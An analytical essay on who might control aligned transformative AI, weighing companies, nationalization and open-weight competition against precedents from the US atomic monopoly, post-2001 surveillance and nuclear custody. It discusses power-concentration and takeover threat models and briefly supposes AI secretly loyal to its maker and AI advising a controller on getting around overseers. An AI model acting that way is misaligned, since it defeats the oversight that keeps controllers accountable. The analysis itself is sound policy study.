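# Who could end up controlling aligned transformative AI

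## What it means to control aligned AI, and how control could be won

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that affects the economy and military power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the writing about its dangers deals with AI that escapes human direction. If engineers solve that problem and the AI does what people tell it to do, the outcome depends on who gives the instructions. The realistic candidates are governments, armies, ruling parties, companies and partnerships among them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists a "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) alongside the better-known danger of a takeover by the AI itself.

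Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could have consequences on the scale of the industrial revolution or larger. They define AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and note that many now expect AGI within a decade.

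### Aligned AI, controllers and decisive advantage

Aligned AI reliably does what its controller intends, whether or not those intentions are good. For example, a president who has postponed an election might order an AI system to find everyone organizing protests and have them arrested before they can meet. If the system finds the right people, hides nothing from the president and would stop if he changed his mind, it is fully aligned, even though the order is bad. Some writers reserve "aligned" for AI that acts well, but the narrower sense keeps the engineering problem separate from the political one.

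The controller is the person or body whose decisions the AI carries out when others object. Without disagreement, nobody can tell who is in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A general, for example, can control a battle but have no say in whether there is a war. The paper also points out that a body with goals may contain smaller bodies with goals of their own. Saying "the government controls the AI" is therefore incomplete without specifying which people in the government control it.

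A decisive advantage is a lead so large that no rival state or company could stop whoever holds it from getting their way. The main dispute below is whether anyone could gain one.

### Four kinds of control

Controlling AI can mean owning the company that makes it, holding the model, setting the values it learns, or directing its use.

Ownership brings votes and profits, though a small stake brings little of either. In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take direct equity stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI And xAI*, 2026). A month later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly floating a plan for each of the leading companies to give US sovereign funds a five percent stake (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*,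 2026). Owning five percent of every frontier lab, meaning every company that trains the most capable models of its time, would not give the government control of any of them.

Holding the model means having its weights, the numbers that training produces, and enough chips to run them. This can be called custody, the term nuclear planners use for physical possession of a weapon, as distinct from the authority to order its use. The developer sets the model's values and rules mostly during training, when it decides what the model will refuse and whose instructions come first. Command means giving the model its everyday work.

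Different people can hold each of these. The table gives two invented cases. The second involves an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

| | A US lab sells a model to the military | A Chinese company publishes a model and a foreign contractor runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the company | Shareholders | Shareholders in China |
| Holds weights and chips | A cloud provider, or the military on its own servers | The contractor, and anyone else with a copy and the chips |
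| Sets values and rules | The lab's leadership and training staff | The Chinese company, until the contractor retrains the model |
| Commands its use | Officers | The contractor's staff |

When people with power over an AI disagree, the controller is whoever prevails, which can depend on how long the dispute lasts. In a dispute lasting an hour, an officer's order may fail because the model was trained to refuse it. Over some weeks, an organization with the weights, chips and skilled staff can retrain the model to comply. Owners can dismiss the management, but that takes meetings and perhaps a lawsuit. A government can override all of them by sending police to the data center, as long as the police can overcome whatever resistance the AI has made possible.

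### How a company could outrun everyone

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gives a short, clear argument in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that a private company could end up as the controller. She starts from the premise that societies will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Developers already need it to find and patch holes in software as fast as other systems discover them. Auditors may need it to catch fraud that moves too fast for people to follow, and armies will eventually need it against AI-run armies.

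This kind of dependence is tolerable while there are several suppliers of about equal quality, as there are now. Cotra observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years.

The rest of her argument depends on AI research speeding up. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, she defines "AI research parity" as the first point at which removing the AIs would slow AI research more than removing all the humans. She roughly guesses that this point is a few years away. The field would then in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, and she expects that within about another year human researchers would only get in the way. Progress during that period would be much faster than now, so a lead of a few months would amount to much more progress than it does today.

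An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Company A is three months ahead of company B, with capability measured in months of progress at today's pace. When AI takes over most of A's research, A moves at five times today's pace for three months and then at twenty times for the next three. B follows the same path three months later.

| Months since A sped up | A's position | B's position | A's lead |
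|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 6 | 75 | 15 | 60 |

B stays three months behind throughout, but by month six that gap represents progress that would have taken five years at the old pace.

The effect requires a growth rate that keeps rising. Under ordinary exponential growth, a fixed head start in time keeps the leader ahead by a constant ratio. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with a rising growth rate in a footnote about economies. The follower's economy has size *e* to the power *t*² at time *t*, and the leader is one unit of time ahead on the same curve. The leader's economy is then larger by a factor of *e* to the power (2*t* + 1), which is about 20 at *t* = 1 and about 150 at *t* = 2.

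A's lead can also shrink. If A uses up the easy gains at month six and drops back to today's pace, B reaches the same point at month nine and A's lead is worth three months again. So a lead of this sort may be temporary, and its holder would have to turn it into a lasting advantage before it shrank. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest doing this by buying up critical minerals and sites for power generation, filing patents on an enormous scale, or using temporary influence to shape regulation.

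Cotra describes two scenarios in which the leader's AI has become so strong that neither human institutions nor rival AI can defend against it. In one, the company sells its AI to the government, and law enforcement and the military come to rely wholly on that one supplier. If the supplier has trained the AI to be loyal to the company's values or its chief executive's orders, the state is like a government staffed by foreign double agents. In the other, the company sells to nobody and uses its private workforce of superintelligent AI to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

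Cotra calls the second branch plausible and says it depends on takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI capability grows once AI does most AI research. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* describes three positions on this. On the fast view, automated research produces vastly superhuman AI within months, and that AI then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop is complete only once machines can also build the chips, factories and power plants, so the change takes years. Many skeptics expect no takeoff, with AI making research modestly faster or merely keeping it from stagnating. If a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons, she writes, the first country to develop AGI would "probably" be able to impose its will on everyone else.

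The weakest step in the argument about companies is the one from software to weapons. Even on the fast view, as Cotra describes it, physical technology improves little while the software is taking off. During that period the company would have the best AI in the world but no army, and it would be based in a state that had one. The government might not notice in time, though, particularly if the company kept its best model to itself.

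Cotra considers three remedies. Keeping several companies about equally advanced would prevent any one of them from gaining a large lead, but this is hard to arrange, and a closer race leaves less time to make the AI safe. She prefers the other two, which are rules for companies. The first would spread access by requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. The second would limit who sets the models' values by requiring companies to train them to obey the law rather than the company, with safeguards against an executive who secretly trains them to do otherwise. Outside inspectors would have to verify compliance with both rules.

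### The race in late 2026

The gap between publicly released proprietary models and open-weight models is small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured it by how long ago a proprietary model first matched the best open models' scores on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most of the earlier flagship open releases that Raschka lists, going back to 2024, were two to six months behind at launch.

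Cotra's argument predicts a steady lag in days, like B's in the illustration above, so such a lag isn't evidence against it. The evidence against it would be a capability gap that stayed the same size while AI took over more and more of the research.

Raschka notes that public scores also omit whatever the labs keep private. And the best model on a public ranking may be unavailable. In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, ranked Claude Fable 5 first on its test of professional work but noted that nobody could use it then.

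The leading companies are so close that no one can say which would be ahead at research parity. A lead that shifts between companies every few months before then may matter less than which company holds it in the quarter when parity is reached.

### Routes that run through states

A government could take over a company that is already ahead. In a comment under Cotra's post, a reader called Linch thought partial or full nationalization was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Linch expected the executive branch would then decide what frontier models are aligned to and when to release them. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing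 that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership, always on the same grounds of safety, security and shared wealth.

A government may not need to formally seize an AI company. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that the US government might buy strategic capabilities from companies that stay independent, or become more closely intertwined with them. It could also put pressure on a company that refused. Outright takeover is harder when the race is close, because a government that seized one of three nearly equal labs would still face the other two, so it would need authority over all of them. This route is open only to states with frontier labs on their soil, currently the United States and, a few months behind, China.

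A state could instead build its own AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses the same precedent to argue that states predictably assert control over strategic technology. It notes that the wartime bomb project was a government program from the start and that no private actor has ever had permission to develop nuclear weapons. But the Manhattan Project had no private competitors to overtake, while a government AI project that began now would start behind the companies. It would need their researchers and chips, and probably their model weights, so in practice it might look much like a takeover of those companies.

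A developer that is behind can catch up by stealing the leader's model weights. If B copies A's weights at month six of the illustration, it jumps from 15 to 75 overnight. Stealing an American lab's weights today would save a Chinese lab about three months, or somewhat more if the American labs have better models in private. Theft therefore helps more when takeoff is faster, and some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. The thief still needs chips to run the stolen model. The model also keeps the values its original owner trained into it, so the thief has reason to be cautious if the model is loyal to its maker.

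Finally, states could agree to share control, for example through a consortium that they own and govern jointly. MacAskill and Moorhouse see two ways that something like a world government could emerge. One country or coalition may become stronger than everyone else combined, or the major powers may agree to stronger common institutions to manage the technology and avoid a race. AI might make such agreements easier to keep by verifiably binding each side's automated forces to the terms. A close race gives each side a reason to make a deal, since neither can be sure of winning. But a leader who expects a three-month lead to grow into a five-year lead has a reason to hold off. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which leaves some room for a deal.

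### The view that no single controller emerges

Many informed people expect none of these routes to lead to dominance, and the commercial evidence so far supports them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. If open models stay good enough at a fraction of the price, AI models could become a commodity, and no supplier could dictate terms. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* notes that they are available to any actor, including contractors in the US defense supply chain.

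Rendall and colleagues report a military version of the same view from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralize a nuclear deterrent, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Skeptics add that brilliant designs still have to be procured and produced. A country with submarines at sea could therefore remain dangerous without matching the leader's AI.

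But open models may lag most in the capabilities that matter for power. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, the best open model on the research group Epoch AI's index of hacking and cyber defense, is more than half a year behind closed models. A weaker model can be good enough for office work, but it is a poor substitute for the best model in a contest that the stronger attacker wins. Open weights also let many people run a model, but few of them have the chips to run millions of copies.

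The disagreement depends on takeoff speed. The present spread of capability is a reasonable guide to the future if takeoff is slow or never comes, but we can infer little from today's small gaps if it is fast. Even if power stayed spread out, it would still matter who the controllers were. If ten states each had a loyal AI system, there would be ten controllers, and the people living under each would have just as much reason to care who it was.

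### Four questions for every candidate

A fair comparison puts the same questions to a general, a party secretary and a chief executive.

1. How could control reach it? A candidate may be well suited to hold this power and have no plausible route to it, or the reverse.
2. Who inside would decide? The answer may be one person, a committee or an electorate, and the number could fall sharply if loyal AI replaced the human staff who can now refuse an order.
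3. What did it do when it held comparable power? No one has yet held a decisive advantage through AI, so the evidence has to come from near cases such as a nuclear monopoly, military rule or control of a vital network.
4. What would restrain it? Courts, rivals, voters, shareholders and the AI's own training might each do so. A restraint counts for most if it would still work after the controller had pulled far ahead.

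## The US government: the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and the presidency today

Between August 1945 and August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This is the closest precedent for a government with a lead in AI that no rival can match. It seems encouraging, because the United States did not use atomic bombs in war again after Nagasaki or attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own. How much we can infer about AI from this restraint depends on why the government held back.

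### How strong the monopoly was

The US nuclear arsenal was tiny for most of the period, according to the official count (Department of Energy 1993). The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 0.015 megatons.

| Year | Bombs | Total yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Another series, from Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, is higher, with 110 bombs for 1948 and 235 for 1949.

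In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, when the country had material for one or two, according to Nuclear Secrecy, a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) calls American atomic power before 1950 a "paper tiger". A 1947 war plan called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities. The planners expected to have at least 100 bombs, but in June 1948 there were barely 50. In 1947 only 22 bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and their crews would have had to fly one-way missions to reach some targets. The United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949, so the air force couldn't locate many of the targets on its lists.

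By 1949 the plan had grown to 147 bombs on 70 cities. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues estimated for the Joint Chiefs of Staff what would happen if every bomb reached its target. Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently, and as many as 2.7 million people would die. The Soviet Union had lost roughly ten times as many people in the war against Germany and had still won. They predicted that the Soviet government would not surrender and that most of its people would become more willing to fight. The Red Army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, until it ran short of fuel.

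The monopoly therefore fell well short of a decisive advantage. The United States could have killed millions of people but probably could not have imposed its will on the Soviet Union.

### The case for striking first

Some people wanted to use the bomb, or at least threaten to. Battle recounts that in September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the Soviets kept stalling. The talks failed anyway. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, privately favored threatening to destroy Soviet cities unless the Soviets withdrew from eastern Germany. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy.

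The military argument for preventive war was more systematic. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces it through official reports and speeches. Its premise was that no defense could stop every bomber, so a country that waited for a surprise attack might lose the war on the first day. On this view, the only safe course was to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of an official report on the bombing of Japan, concluded that an enemy commits an act of war simply by building a force intended to destroy the United States, and that attacking that force would therefore count as defense.

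This reasoning reached the president. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini concluded that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defense, and that the country should revise its definition of aggression. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider the change, and they bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him. Truman did not adopt the change, and he later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

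The most public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief of staff removed him from his post. A strike had become more dangerous by then, but its supporters also thought it was more urgent.

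### Berlin in 1948

In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin, and the United States and Britain supplied the city by air. In mid-July some sixty B-29 bombers flew to bases in Britain (Butler 2020, *History of Bombers in Europe*). These aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, and the bombs stayed in the United States, but the deployment looked like an atomic threat because a B-29 had bombed Hiroshima.

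On July 21 Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, which a civilian agency held. Wellerstein (2025) reconstructs the meeting from the diary of the agency's chairman, David Lilienthal. Truman told the generals and secretaries that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" and that it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had decided to refuse the request.

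In September Truman tacitly approved a secret policy paper, NSC-30, under which the president alone would decide whether to use atomic weapons. He told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make that decision, but assured them that he would if necessary.

Stalin lifted the Berlin blockade in May 1949. Some scholars think the atomic monopoly helped, because the Soviets feared a war with the United States and kept the blockade limited. If so, the bombs gave Truman leverage without his having to drop one.

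### Why Truman let the monopoly end

The favorable explanation is that a democracy chose restraint, and good evidence supports part of it. Truman ordered a halt to atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki, and Wellerstein shows that he repeatedly said in private that he never wanted to order another atomic attack. He also kept the planned defense budget for 1950 to about $15 billion when the armed services had asked for $29 billion, partly because he feared that rearming would provoke the Soviets. A president determined to exploit the monopoly would have bought bombers much faster. Critics' claim that the United States held back only because its forces were weak doesn't explain why Truman kept them weak.

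But war would also have brought heavy losses. Battle counts 175 Soviet divisions in 1948, plus 75 from Eastern Europe, against fewer than 20 Western ones. Evangelista argued in *Stalin's Postwar Army Reappraised* (1982) that many of the Soviet divisions were far below strength, but American planners still expected to retreat to the Rhine. The United States could also have lost its allies in Europe if it had attacked the Soviet atomic program. Officials thought they had more time, since the CIA's best guess for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The United States also tried to stop the program through diplomacy, but the Soviet Union rejected its proposal for international control.

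The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki further weakens the favorable explanation. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* reports a consensus among historians that Truman's main aim was to end the war with Japan, and that the older theory that he wanted to intimidate Moscow is overstated. Still, Truman used the bomb against Japan, which couldn't retaliate in kind, but not against the Soviet Union, which could have invaded Western Europe. That fits a simple calculation of risk. It also fits a moral rule against starting wars, because the war with Japan was already under way, so the two cases don't show which mattered more.

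Democratic institutions were also less responsible for the restraint than the phrase "restraint by a democracy" suggests. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces part of a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control. McMahon complained that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred. Voters and most of Congress could not judge atomic policy without knowing how many bombs the country had. Much depended on Truman himself, and another president might have listened to Forrestal.

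AI could remove both of the likely reasons for restraint. Truman objected to killing civilians, and his planners feared the Red Army. A president with a decisive lead in AI might be able to disable a rival's data centers or missiles without killing anyone or risking an invasion. A better guide would be a case in which the government had a new power that it could use with little risk and hide easily.

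### Surveillance after September 2001

Electronic surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001 fits that description. On October 4 President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international calls and emails without warrants. He also let it collect bulk records of who had phoned and emailed whom. A 1978 law required a special court to approve wiretaps of this kind inside the United States. John Yoo, the only lawyer in the Justice Department's legal advice office who knew of the program at first, wrote that the president's war powers allowed it anyway. Bush renewed the authorization about every 45 days, and only a few members of Congress received briefings.

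The first effective resistance came from inside the executive branch. In March 2004 new lawyers at the Justice Department concluded that part of the program was unlawful, and the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to approve it. Bush renewed it without Comey's approval, then gave way when Comey, the FBI director and other officials prepared to resign. But within months the administration persuaded the special court, which met in secret and normally heard only the government's side, to authorize the collection of internet records. The court authorized the collection of phone records in 2006.

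Congress and the ordinary courts took much longer. *The New York Times* revealed the warrantless wiretaps in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. In 2008 Congress passed a law that authorized much of the wiretapping and shielded the phone companies from lawsuits. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the 2008 law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Four months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a secret order for the phone records of millions of Americans.

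The government's own privacy oversight board then reported, in January 2014, that it knew of no case in which the phone-records program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the program. Congress banned bulk collection the next month but left the 2008 law in force, and the NSA stopped bulk collection in November. By then the government had collected Americans' phone records for fourteen years and had kept the program officially secret for nearly twelve of them.

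In the government's favor, the oversight board found no sign of bad faith among the officials who ran the phone-records program, and the checks did eventually end it. But if a lead of a few months in AI can become overwhelming within a year, as Cotra thinks possible, a correction that takes fourteen years would come far too late. The only check that worked within weeks was senior officials' refusal to cooperate.

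### Who would decide today

If the US government controlled transformative AI, the president would make the most important decisions. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and the president can dismiss the heads of the military and intelligence agencies, which would run the systems and advise on their use. NSC-30 gives the president sole authority over nuclear weapons, but AI has no comparable settled rule.

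Congress can withhold funding, hold hearings and pass laws. But a law that limits the president needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Removing a president takes a majority in the House and two-thirds of the Senate.

Courts act only when someone with the right to sue brings a case. They can rule quickly when the government acts in public. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. That ruling would be a serious obstacle to a president who tried to seize an AI company without authority from Congress. It would do much less to stop a classified use of AI that no potential plaintiff knew about. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2024 that former presidents have immunity from prosecution for many official acts, which gives a president less reason to hesitate.

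In practice, the controller would be whoever was president at the time. Cotra's rough guess is that AI research parity is a few years away, and President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so that person might be Trump or a successor not yet chosen. Anyone who favors government control has to be comfortable with a range of possible presidents, and with the checks on the worst of them.

### The checks in 2025 and 2026

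The US score on the Liberal Democracy Index, a widely used measure of those checks, fell by 24 percent in 2025, and the country's rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179, according to the news summary *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year*. The index, published by the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and with limits on the executive from courts and the legislature. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over fifty years. The worst decline was in the measure of the legislature's ability to constrain the president, which lost a third of its value and reached its lowest point in more than a century.

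Nord and colleagues describe the electoral parts of the index as stable "for now". However, V-Dem evaluates those parts only in national election years, so, as the University of Gothenburg explains, they could not have changed in 2025.

White House spokeswoman Olivia Wales called V-Dem's analysis "a ridiculous claim made by an irrelevant, blatantly biased organization" and described Trump as a champion of freedom and democracy, according to an NPR story carried by Connecticut Public (2026). The same story reports that Freedom House, a think tank in Washington, also found that the US had one of the largest declines among free countries. Bright Line Watch, which surveys hundreds of scholars at American universities, later found that US democracy had stabilized at a lower level, according to Verity News' *Trump is dismantling democracy at 'unprecedented' speed, global report finds*.

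Vox points out that all three projects rely on experts' answers to questionnaires. If the experts share a bias against the president, agreement among the projects does little to correct it. The scores are still useful evidence about Congress and the courts, but a 24 percent fall is less precise than it looks.

Court rulings and elections provide evidence that doesn't depend on expert opinion. The Supreme Court has ruled both for and against presidential power. In June 2025 it limited individual judges' ability to block federal policies nationwide, and in December it refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area while a lawsuit continued. In November 2026 voters gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, had called these elections a critical test. The defeat of the president's party is strong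 evidence that American voters can still take power away from the people who hold it.

The new Congress will be able to investigate what the executive branch is doing with AI. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Congress can also attach conditions to the money it provides. It will not be able to override a veto without many Republican votes, and it can investigate only programs it knows about.

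### Proposals for a single national project

Several groups want the government to build superintelligence itself, or to direct the companies that do. The most detailed plan is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris 2025). Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI and interviewed more than a hundred specialists, argue that whoever first builds and controls superintelligence will gain a decisive and possibly permanent advantage. They also think Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, so the United States has no real lead until it secures the labs. The security they want includes new data centers far from cities and components that do not come from China. Such security takes years to build, so they conclude that the government should start before it is sure it needs the project.

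A second part of the plan is to slow China down. Harris and Harris want a project tied from the start to operations that disrupt rival ones, and they would extend the American lead "by any means necessary". Truman's advisers similarly argued in 1947 that the United States should act before the enemy gained a capability that would be intolerable and that defenses would fail to stop. Sabotage is far less terrible than atomic bombing, so a president might approve it more readily. Harris and Harris acknowledge that the contest could escalate, possibly to nuclear war. They also expect China to notice the project at once, because nobody could hide its use of electricity.

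They are frank about what success would mean inside the United States. A few people would control the most powerful technology ever made, and a political appointee with a four-year term might wield more power than any leader in history. They propose to restrain these people with something like the nuclear chain of command:

- Several officials would have to approve major decisions independently.
- Overseers would talk directly to the researchers, who would have legal protection if they reported problems.
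- Leaders would answer ultimately to elected representatives.

Harris and Harris recognize that oversight is difficult because it takes time and shares secrets with more people, while the project is meant to be fast and secret. McMahon made the same complaint in 1949. Nuclear weapons are also easier to control through procedures, because an officer with a missile can do little except aim and launch it, whereas someone with a superintelligent AI can ask it for almost anything, including advice on getting around the overseers.

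### The case against government control

Adam Thierer's objection, in his article for the R Street Institute, is mainly economic. He argues that societies discover which technologies work through competition. If the government owned AI companies or shares in them, officials would have to decide which firms deserved support and which technical approaches to pursue. He thinks ordinary taxes and generally applicable regulations can deal with the risks. His argument is persuasive for AI as a commercial product, but less so if one company is about to gain a decisive advantage, because competition would soon end anyway.

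The political objection still applies in that case. A government already has police, prisons and an army, so giving it the best AI as well would remove one of the few remaining sources of power outside the state. Supporters of a national project reply that a chief executive with the same AI would answer to even fewer people, and that voters can at least dismiss a president. The 2026 midterms support their point about elections. But the winner of an election would inherit the AI, and a president who expected to lose would have it during the campaign.

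Harris and Harris add that an American project is much more likely than a Chinese one to have public oversight. That is a good reason to prefer the US government to the Chinese Communist Party, but it doesn't show that a single project is better than several competing labs. Today a president who wanted to misuse the most capable AI would have to persuade or coerce several companies, some of which might refuse in public. With a single national project, the president might only need to replace the director.

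## Civilian or military custody: the US nuclear arsenal from 1946 to 1967

A government that obtained transformative AI would have to decide which of its own organizations should hold it. The United States faced this decision with atomic bombs. In 1946 Congress gave custody of them to a civilian agency. The armed forces gradually took over, and by 1967 they held every finished weapon. The authority to use the weapons came from the president throughout.

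Both sides of the custody dispute had a good argument, and the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the conflict between these arguments the always/never dilemma. As Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee, deterrence works only if the country can always deliver a nuclear strike, but nobody should ever be able to set off a weapon by accident or without a valid order. A bomb in a civilian vault is hard to misuse but slow to reach, while one on an aircraft at the end of a runway is ready within minutes, with little except discipline to keep the pilot from taking off with it. In his earlier book *Guarding the Guardians*, Feaver follows US custody policy from 1945 onward and asks how civilians can keep effective control of nuclear weapons.

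### The Atomic Energy Act

The first bill Congress considered would have let serving officers sit on the board in charge of atomic energy and run its daily work. Congress rejected it and passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) under five full-time civilians. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, objected to civilian custody of the weapons, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Supporters of the Act thought continued military control went against American traditions and expected scientists to work more willingly for civilians.

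The AEC developed, built and kept the bombs, but the Act let the president direct the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defense required it. Later presidents could therefore end civilian custody without asking Congress to change the law. The Act covered who held the bombs but not who could order their use, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on the website President and the Bomb.

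Congress also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to watch over the program. It had nine members from each house and its own expert staff.

### The military's request in 1948

*History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a secret account compiled by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), describes the dispute. At first the armed forces were not ready to take custody of the bombs. When officials briefed Truman on the stockpile in April 1947, none of the bombs was assembled, and no teams were qualified to assemble them. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argued that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. Scientists had to inspect and test them regularly, and this work taught them how to improve the design.

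Officers replied that they couldn't rely on a weapon they had never handled. General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the armed forces' atomic weapons organization, argued in 1948 that a single chain of command should run from the president to the units that would fight. If "two masters" controlled one function, he wrote, confusion alone might keep people from acting.

Defense Secretary Forrestal made a similar case when he asked Truman for custody that July, during the Berlin blockade. *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a 1975 study by Wainstein, describes both sides. Forrestal warned that dividing responsibility for the bombs would risk mistakes and delay if an enemy attacked. He also wanted to store them in the best places for launching a strike. Lilienthal, the AEC chairman, answered that the atomic bomb was not just another weapon, because its use would have the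 widest international consequences. He thought the services were also using the custody question to find out when the president would use the bomb and against what targets.

Truman had several reasons for refusing. A week before the meeting he told Forrestal that he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. He also had trouble getting the service chiefs to follow instructions, and in May he had reprimanded them in writing. His budget director, James Webb, thought that handing atomic bombs to "competing, jealous, insubordinate Services" was a "terrible prospect".

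According to Forrestal's diary, Truman privately said that the coming election had influenced him and that they could revisit the question afterward. But in April 1949, five months after winning, he told the AEC's scientific advisers that the decision would stand for as long as he had anything to do with it. The election was therefore probably not his main concern.

### The first transfers

The nuclear material in early bombs came in a separate capsule, which a crew inserted before use. This allowed a compromise in which the military would hold the rest of the bomb while the AEC kept the capsule. Wainstein considers this feature the key to the eventual settlement, because it let the two sides resolve the dispute in stages.

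By 1950 military personnel were already doing most of the AEC's custody work. At a storage site called Baker, eleven AEC employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons. In March the AEC itself offered to hand over the non-nuclear parts to the military. The Korean War began in June, and by the end of July 89 sets of these parts were in Britain for American bombers. Aircraft would fly the nuclear capsules over from the United States if the president ordered it.

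Truman first gave the armed forces complete bombs in April 1951, when he transferred nine of them. The Air Force moved them to Guam in June. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor at the AEC, telephoned the White House when he learned of the request for the bombs, but Truman had already decided. The AEC could look after the bombs but had no say in whether to give them up. A month earlier, Dean had said that AEC custody was an empty concept because the military did so much of the work.

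### How the armed forces gained custody

President Eisenhower moved much faster. In June 1953 he approved sending capsules to Guam and to aircraft carriers, and in December 1954 he agreed to spread weapons among bases at home and abroad as far as military readiness required.

The table's figures up to 1957 come from Wainstein's counts. The later figures come from the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), except those for January 1961, which come from President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*.

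| Date | Weapons in the stockpile | Share in military custody |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 169 | None |
| 1951 | 438 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,161 | Under 1% |
| 1954 | 1,630 | 10% |
| 1955 | 2,280 | 34% |
| 1957 | 5,828 | 39% |
| 1959 | 12,305 | About 82% |
| January 1961 | Over 18,000 | 90% |
| 1966 | About 30,000 | About 94% |
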